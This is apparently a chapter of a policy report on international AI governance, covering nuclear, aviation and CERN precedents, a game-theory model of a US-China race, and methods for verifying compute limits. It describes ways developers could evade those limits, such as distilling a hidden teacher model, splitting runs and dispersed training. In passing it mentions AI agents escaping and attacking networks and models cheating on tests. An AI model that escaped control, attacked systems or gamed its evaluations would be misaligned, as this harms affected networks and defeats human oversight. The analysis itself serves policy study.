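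The summits have had no permanent staff to check whether participants kept their promises. Each host also chooses its own theme, so the British summit had "safety" in its title, the French one "action" and the Indian one "impact". The G7, a group of rich democracies, has a similar problem with continuity. It invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch with its leaders in June 2026, but Tanner and colleagues found that the leaders' declarations did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's scheme for companies to report on their safety measures.

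National AI institutes from nine countries and the EU formed a network in November 2024. Its members include Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya, but not China. They test models together, which shows them where their methods give different results. This is useful groundwork for common standards, because countries cannot agree on a limit if their laboratories measure the same model differently. But the network has no powers of its own, and it dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2025.

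The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed that month, but the treaty binds only countries that ratify it. Those countries must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they have more freedom in how they deal with private companies. The treaty exempts national security and most research on systems that are not yet in use. It could help someone whom a government algorithm had treated unfairly, but it would do little about a dangerous model that is still inside a laboratory.

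### Why developing countries want access and a voice

Most countries have no part in building the systems that could harm them. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. The UN panel cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were absent from the major discussions on governing AI. China's delegate urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and China has become the main sponsor of that demand.

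Giving these countries a voice would also improve safety testing. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". People can also bypass a model's safeguards more easily in some less common languages. An institute that tests a model only in English will miss these failures, and a criminal anywhere can exploit the weaker safeguards by switching languages.

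Access is harder to reconcile with safety, because a country that receives the weights of a powerful model can also misuse it. However, the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports the panel's conclusion that countries do not need frontier models to benefit from AI. Specialised systems have already helped in health and agriculture. A wealthy country could share these freely, along with data, training and computing power, while keeping the most dangerous models under supervision.

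Supervised access creates dependence, though. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, customers worldwide lost them for nearly three weeks. Many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure chip and mineral supplies, now want assurances that this will not happen again. A promise of access is more valuable if the supplier cannot break it alone, which is a reason to write it into an international agreement.

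### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

People who want a stronger body often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to nuclear plants. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something similar for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and restrict their use. Governments founded the IAEA after a far bolder plan had failed.

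In March 1946, American officials and scientists proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. They thought inspectors could not police plants controlled by national governments, because much of the same equipment could make either reactor fuel or bomb material. If the authority ran the plants, a government that wanted bombs would have to seize one, and everybody would notice.

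Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN that June. He added that countries that broke the rules would be sure to be punished, and that no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls later. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreigners while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb, but the United States would have had to disarm under the Soviet plan before anyone could check what Stalin was building.

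A UN commission endorsed the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Probably neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was ready for a deal on atomic weapons. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in 1945, and the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied these negotiations in 2021 for lessons about AI, concluded that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical".

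Governments settled for much less when they founded the IAEA in 1957. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons, but it owns no mines and runs no power plants. It gained most of its present role from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Under the NPT, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for a right to civilian nuclear technology.

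In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although around 30 have at some time explored getting them. American security guarantees and threats of sanctions probably did as much as IAEA inspections to keep the number low. Inspectors missed a large secret programme in Iraq during the 1980s, partly because they could visit only the sites Iraq had declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to sign it. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, after announcing its withdrawal from the NPT. The IAEA can report an offender to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

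### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The NPT mainly restricts countries that do not have nuclear weapons. With advanced AI, the danger comes chiefly from the two leading countries. An agency that copied the NPT would inspect countries such as Brazil and Kenya and exempt the United States and China. To be useful, it would have to hold the strongest powers to the same limits as other countries, which the Baruch Plan attempted and the IAEA has never done.

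Most countries could also give up nuclear weapons at little economic cost, because a reactor generates electricity whether or not its owner has a bomb. The skills that make a frontier model dangerous also make it valuable, so a country could not give up the danger as easily. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check that none is missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. AI chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. In 2024 Michael Vermeer of RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He thought nuclear governance would be a suitable model if AI posed grave risks and needed physical resources that governments could monitor. Better algorithms could reduce AI's need for those resources.

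The public had seen what a nuclear bomb could do before diplomats began to negotiate. Even so, 12 years passed between Hiroshima and the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and 25 before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Few forecasters who expect rapid AI progress think governments have that long.

Nuclear history also shows that sharing a technology's benefits can spread its dangers. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it for a nuclear explosion in 1974. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. This is another reason to start by sharing specialised AI tools.

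Two parts of the IAEA's record are more encouraging. Its inspections cost about €150 million a year, roughly what the largest cloud companies are spending on capital projects every two hours in 2026, so money would not be the main obstacle. And after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took only five months to negotiate a treaty requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. A similar duty to report serious AI incidents would not require inspectors or agreement about whether superintelligence is near. Governments would have to define an incident, and companies would want to protect their secrets, but both problems look far more manageable than a worldwide limit on training.

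### Could AI copy aviation or CERN?

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits whether national regulators meet them. It does not license pilots or ground aircraft. Other countries create the pressure to comply, because they can turn away aircraft from a country that fails. Since 1992 the United States has assessed foreign regulators itself and barred airlines from adding American routes if their home country falls below the standard.

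In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation for civilian AI that would certify countries rather than companies. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. National regulators would keep most of the power, which makes the idea easier for governments to accept than inspection by a world agency.

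Flying has become far safer under this system. MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death per flight fell from one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better engines, radar and training also contributed, so ICAO is responsible for only part of this improvement.

The threat of exclusion is weaker against a country that everyone depends on. If the United States failed certification, other members would lose most of the best models and chips, and they would probably look for an excuse to keep trading. An import ban would also do nothing about a system that escaped from a laboratory before anyone sold it. Standards would also be harder to write than in aviation, where they draw on a century of crashes, because nobody yet knows what a safe superintelligence would require.

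Under other proposals, countries would do research together, as they do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and it now has 25 members. It does no military work and publishes its results, which include the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. Former wartime enemies have worked there for decades on machines that none of them could easily have built alone.

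A CERN for AI could study safety or, more ambitiously, build frontier AI itself. Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested the first version in 2023, with companies lending it their models. They recognised that companies might refuse, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from those companies, where their work could have more direct effect. The second version would need far more money than CERN, whose yearly budget of around $1.5 billion is about a five-hundredth of what the largest cloud companies are projected to spend on capital projects in 2026. If governments funded a laboratory that could keep up, it would join the race or, if they also closed its competitors, hold a dangerous amount of power. CERN never faced this problem because nobody wanted to use Higgs bosons for commercial or military purposes.

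### One agency or many?

In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined whether AI needs a single international organisation. A central body can save small countries the expense of attending dozens of meetings, and it stops companies and governments from choosing whichever forum has the weakest requirements. But it takes years to set up and is hard to reform. Strict rules would discourage countries from joining, and rules lax enough to attract everybody would achieve little. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be an improvement, but a bad one that nobody could replace might be worse than many separate bodies.

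Since then the field has become more crowded and more divided. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to base in Shanghai. They include no Western countries and few African ones. Pax Silica, which is led by the United States, has 24 signatories. In a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, several policy specialists feared that the two groups would harden the split between the Chinese and American camps. Both groups mainly offer their members technology and trade, so neither is a substitute for an agreement on safety.

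How much centralisation helps depends on the function. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguished problems that one good effort can solve from problems where the outcome depends on the weakest participant. Assessing evidence is closer to the first kind. If three scientific panels worked independently and each had a 70 per cent chance of spotting a danger, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. Several panels are therefore better than one, although the two that now exist overlap too much to get the full benefit.

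Preventing a catastrophe depends on the weakest participant. If ten countries could each build a dangerous system, and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of preventing a disaster, the chance that all ten would succeed would be about 60 per cent. Separate groups of countries with different rules would leave gaps. A new agency would therefore add most by checking compliance among the countries able to build frontier AI, and least by writing another assessment. However, the great powers are least willing to give up control over compliance.

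For the other functions, one speaker in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought the UN could coordinate existing bodies instead of creating new ones. This would be realistic for standards, training and incident reports, but the UN cannot make a country that has withdrawn return. Participants agreed that any forum would do better if the United States took part.

A compliance agency would not need every country as a founding member, but it would need a way to represent countries that do not build frontier AI. The IAEA's 35-member board reserves some seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the rest by region. A similar board for an AI agency would give the United States and China permanent influence without letting them decide everything between themselves.

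## Could the United States and China make and verify an agreement?

An international AI agency could achieve little unless the United States and China wanted to limit frontier AI. Together they hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so a deal would cover most of the world's capacity to build dangerous systems. But each would worry that the other was cheating, so a deal would need verification, a way for each country to check that the other complies.

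### Why both countries might race

Suppose each government can either slow its AI development or race. In the table, the first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China slows, the United States gets 3 points by slowing too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets nothing by slowing and 1 point by racing. Racing is better by one point in both cases, and the same is true for China. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

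A country racing alone would get the value of 4 only if it could control what it built. If the danger of losing control cut that value to 2, each country would do better to slow if the other slowed, but would still do better to race if the other raced. The outcome would therefore depend on trust. If a government thinks its rival will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so slowing is better when p is above one half.

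Fear of losing raises how sure a government must be that its rival will slow down before it does so itself. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argued on Lawfare that a race for AI supremacy is misguided, but they acknowledged that coming second could mean annihilation in a war. If slowing alone were worth −10 instead of 0, a government would have to be 92 per cent sure that its rival would slow too. Persuading both governments that racing is dangerous may therefore not be enough to stop them.

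Verification can make honesty the better choice even in the first game. Suppose the two countries have agreed to slow down, and each will start racing if it discovers the other racing. A country that cheats gets 4 points if the other doesn't notice and 1 if it does. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d, points on average. Honesty is worth 3 points, so it is better than cheating when d is above one third. Two independent checks that each have a 20 per cent chance of exposing a cheat have a 36 per cent chance together, which is above that threshold, so no single check has to be very good.

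| Assumption | Chance of detection above which cheating stops paying |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 33% |
| Sanctions cut a detected cheat's result from 1 to −2 | 17% |
| Even if both are honest, there is a 10% chance that a false alarm ends the deal | 40% |
| Detection comes late, so the cheat keeps some of its lead and gets 2 instead of 1 | 50% |
| Undetected racing is worth 10 instead of 4 | 78% |

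The last row describes the fear that a secret project could reach superintelligence first and dominate the world. A government that took this fear seriously would want checks that usually caught such a project early.

### What could inspectors check?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to monitor AI chips or control their use, and rates each as usable now, close to ready, in need of research, or speculative. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and intelligence agencies may have better, unpublished tools. The table below groups the main methods into layers and adds insiders, whom the hardware survey does not cover.

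| Layer | What it could detect | What works today | What remains research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Chips missing from a country's declared total | Analysis of trade data, with a chip registry close to ready | Identity marks that nobody can forge |
| Data centre location and power | Large undeclared sites and chips that have moved | Power monitoring and infrared images, with location software close to ready | Location hardware that resists tampering |
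| On-site inspection | Banned work at known sites | Visits and interviews | Continuous monitoring that can catch deliberate deception |
| Records of what chips computed | Training runs above a limit | Billing records, and software that recognises training when the owner cooperates | Meters inside chips and proof of how a model was trained |
| Insiders | Secret projects and false records | Whistleblowing and espionage | Little, since the main problem is protecting people who talk |

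Verification could start with counting chips, because few factories can make them. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants produced reasonably advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated production of the most advanced kind. Inspectors could compare factories' sales records with the chips each country declares, but small errors would matter. If the records listed 20 million chips, a 1 per cent error would be 200,000 chips, twice as many as xAI's Colossus data centre had when it opened in 2024. The United States would also need records from Chinese factories, and Beijing might distrust records from Taiwan, which it claims as its territory.

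Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and give off so much heat, but small ones are easier to miss. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, roughly as much as 120 American homes use. Inspectors also cannot tell from power consumption alone whether a computer is training AI or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published estimate of how often this confusion would cause false alarms.

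Software could check where a chip is. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method can find chips that somebody has moved, as long as they still reply. A chip that stops replying may be hidden, broken or switched off, and inspectors would have to find out which.

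### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Inspection needs no new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and logs of computing jobs but not change them. They could also question employees, examine the hardware, and use AI to search the records for anything suspicious. Most of these records already exist, because companies log their experiments and many record what employees do on their screens.

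Inspectors with this much access could enforce rules that a meter on a chip could not. They could check, for example, that no company lets AI agents run research by themselves for long periods, or that a data centre meant for serving customers is not used to train models.

AI Frontiers compares inspecting AI companies to the work of the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But those inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build them, whereas someone who reads an AI company's code learns its most valuable secrets. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal much of this information by hacking companies or bribing staff. That is probably true, but inspections would reveal more, and faster. China is behind and would gain more from the exchange, so American companies and officials would have a strong reason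 to refuse. The two governments could reduce the problem by inspecting data centres and job logs first and research code later.

Records of what chips computed would reveal less about a company's methods. Cloud providers already know how many chips a customer used, for how long and with how much power. In one test, software analysing such signals recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But if it misjudged 5 per cent of jobs, and only 10 in 1,000 were training runs, it would flag about 50 harmless jobs along with 9 or 10 training runs. Researchers have not systematically tested it against people who disguise their training.

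Proof of training would be stronger evidence. A developer would save copies of a model at intervals during training, and inspectors would rerun a few of those intervals to check that the declared data and method turn one copy into the next. Nobody has yet made this secure and efficient enough for a frontier model. Meters built into chips could count calculations directly, but they also need research, and a government that owned the chips would have years to attack the meters in its own laboratories. Ansari thinks the realistic aim is hardware that shows signs of tampering, since a state could alter a few chips by hand but would struggle to alter thousands. It would be more serious if a state planted a flaw at the factory, because that would affect every chip made there.

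None of these records would help if the secret project were at a site that inspectors did not know about, though an insider might reveal it. If 200 people knew about the project and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year is 87 per cent. But the chances would not be independent if everyone feared the same police. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and the West learned its true size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the laboratories, defected to Britain in 1989. By then the programme had been running for about 15 years.

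### How long would these checks keep working?

Better algorithms weaken any method that relies on chips. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, then in just under four years a hidden stock equal to 1.5 per cent of the world's AI chips could do what all those chips can do today. A small secret project probably could not improve its algorithms that fast on its own, but it could use any methods other researchers published.

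Developers could also get round a limit on training runs. Ansari describes a company that trains a large "teacher" model, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller model that falls below the limit. Further training on a finished model usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. A model can also perform better when it uses more compute to answer each question, which a limit on training does not cover. Inspectors inside the company would have a good chance of detecting these methods, but inspectors with only chip records might miss them.

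Training on dispersed hardware could be hard to detect. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. The computers that trained one of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, so their traffic would be hard to recognise as training. A developer could also split a large run into pieces that each fall below a reporting limit. RAND calculated that BLOOM's training could in theory have been divided into 58 separate jobs.

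These models were much smaller than frontier ones, and it is unclear whether dispersed training can keep up. Spreading chips out makes power monitoring and satellite images less useful, but a developer still needs the same number of chips, and inspectors can still compare sales records with declared chips.

Governments may have limited time to build better verification tools. Ansari cites an estimate that chip meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to become common enough. A programme that began in early 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. Dispersed training and new chip factories outside American influence would make such meters hard to impose by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic case, or by about 2036 in the optimistic case.

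Agreeing on chips that a foreign government could switch off is even harder. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking or shut-off features, and Nvidia said they did not. Ansari notes that controlling such switches would give the countries that make chips great power over the countries that buy them. A switch that needed both governments' consent would be fairer, but nobody has built one.

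### What have the two governments agreed?

Washington and Beijing have agreed to much less than any of these methods would require. American and Chinese officials discussed AI before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Both governments then announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical.

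The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, but the Chinese text uses "AI". The talks are therefore about AI of all kinds, and neither text mentions limits on systems that far exceed human ability.

The channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese networks, as agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face that summer, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could help. But it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel is also useful only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023,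 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi said AI should develop under human control. The Center for American Progress had urged the two countries to use the September meeting to start gaining time for safety work, but neither text commits either country to slowing down.

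In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control. Trump also said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

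The next day Bessent was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) did not find this in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) says neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

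| Subject | What the governments said | In writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on risks and benefits | Both agreed to hold them | Yes, from both in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both agreed to set one up | Yes, from both in September, without a definition of an incident |
| Sharing methods for testing models | Bessent expected it | Only in his prepared speech |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent said the presidents had agreed | No |
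| Slowing AI development | Neither promised it | No |

The rivalry continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. By early December, neither government had announced anything further on AI. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

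### What might persuade China to slow down?

China's official position, set out in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, is that AI should remain under human control. But the initiative also says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of technology. A treaty that locked in the American lead would be hard to reconcile with this position. In 2020 China refused to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal was much smaller than theirs.

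In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that China will not agree to stay in second place permanently. They argue that the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a deal under which both countries slow down. In the race game, the threat makes refusing a deal less valuable to China. Throttling could also punish cheating, so a deal could work with weaker verification.

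The obvious way for the United States to press China into an agreement is to restrict its access to chips, where the American advantage is largest. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making them. But he noticed that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they are allowed to buy, because China wants to build its own. This leverage weakens each year that China succeeds, and research that Ansari cites suggests that very strict controls can speed up its progress. The United States has also tightened its controls without asking for a slowdown in return. Beijing would need to believe that a deal would ease the restrictions, but American officials describe them as a way to stay ahead.

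Shlomit Wagman led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments check one another's efforts against financial crime. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she thinks Washington and Beijing could agree on warning signs instead of bargaining over the general speed of AI. Examples include a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts by models to cheat on tests. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards were improving, both countries would slow or pause specified work. Verification would only have to make cheating risky and expensive enough to deter it.

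This fits China's public statements best, because it rests on keeping AI under human control and does not require the two countries to agree about censorship or military use. It could also grow out of existing talks, since experts who compare testing methods could try to define the warning signs. China has officials who could apply them at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes China's AI rules as the most extensive in the world, with compulsory registration and testing of models, and says they did not slow innovation dramatically.

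The hard part is deciding which country has to slow down. American models will probably show the warning signs first. If only the country whose models showed them had to slow down, Chinese companies could catch up, and the US government would object. If both countries had to stop where they were, China would remain behind. One compromise would let China reach the American level and then hold both countries there, like the enforced tie in *AI 2040*. Before giving up its lead, the US government would have to believe that the danger was greater than the value of being ahead.

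### Slowing down alone, or refusing to slow

The United States could also slow down without China's agreement and use up some of its lead. *America First* considers this option on the grounds that only the United States can produce a frontier model. Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety rules would have too small an effect to decide the race. His argument is persuasive for rules such as testing before release, but less so for a deliberate slowdown, which has to delay development to work.

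Amodei estimates the American lead at 6 to 12 months. If that is right, and American companies halved their pace while Chinese ones kept theirs, China would catch up after roughly one to two years. By then the slowdown would have delayed American AI by 6 to 12 months. With a milder slowdown, China would take longer to catch up, but the total delay would be the same.

The lead would last longer if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models, and the American advantage in compute could help American companies pull ahead again. China would not have to agree to anything, so its objections to unequal treaties would not matter. But the United States would have less to bargain with if it had already used up its lead before talks began.

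The Trump administration prefers not to slow down at all. Bessent says American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says criminals and others are using in cyberattacks. If China would cheat on any agreement and inspectors could not catch it, racing would be the better choice in both versions of the game. A government that distrusts Beijing could also reasonably want to wait and negotiate from a stronger position.

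A lead of 6 to 12 months matters most if AI improves extremely fast at the end, because a small head start then becomes decisive. But people would also have the least time to find and correct a misaligned system in that case. If progress is gradual, China will reach each capability within about a year of the United States, and the United States will have gained much less by racing. If the United States refuses to slow down, China also has no reason to slow down, whatever Xi says about human control.

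Even a government that intends to race could help develop verification, since it might want an agreement later and the tools will take years to build. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) draws on several precedents, including a joint experiment from the Cold War. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured the size of an explosion at each. In 1974 the two countries had signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests, but they had never ratified it, largely because Washington doubted that it could check Soviet compliance. The treaty came into force in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar trial at one data centre in each country, using old chips and a model that both governments had already seen.
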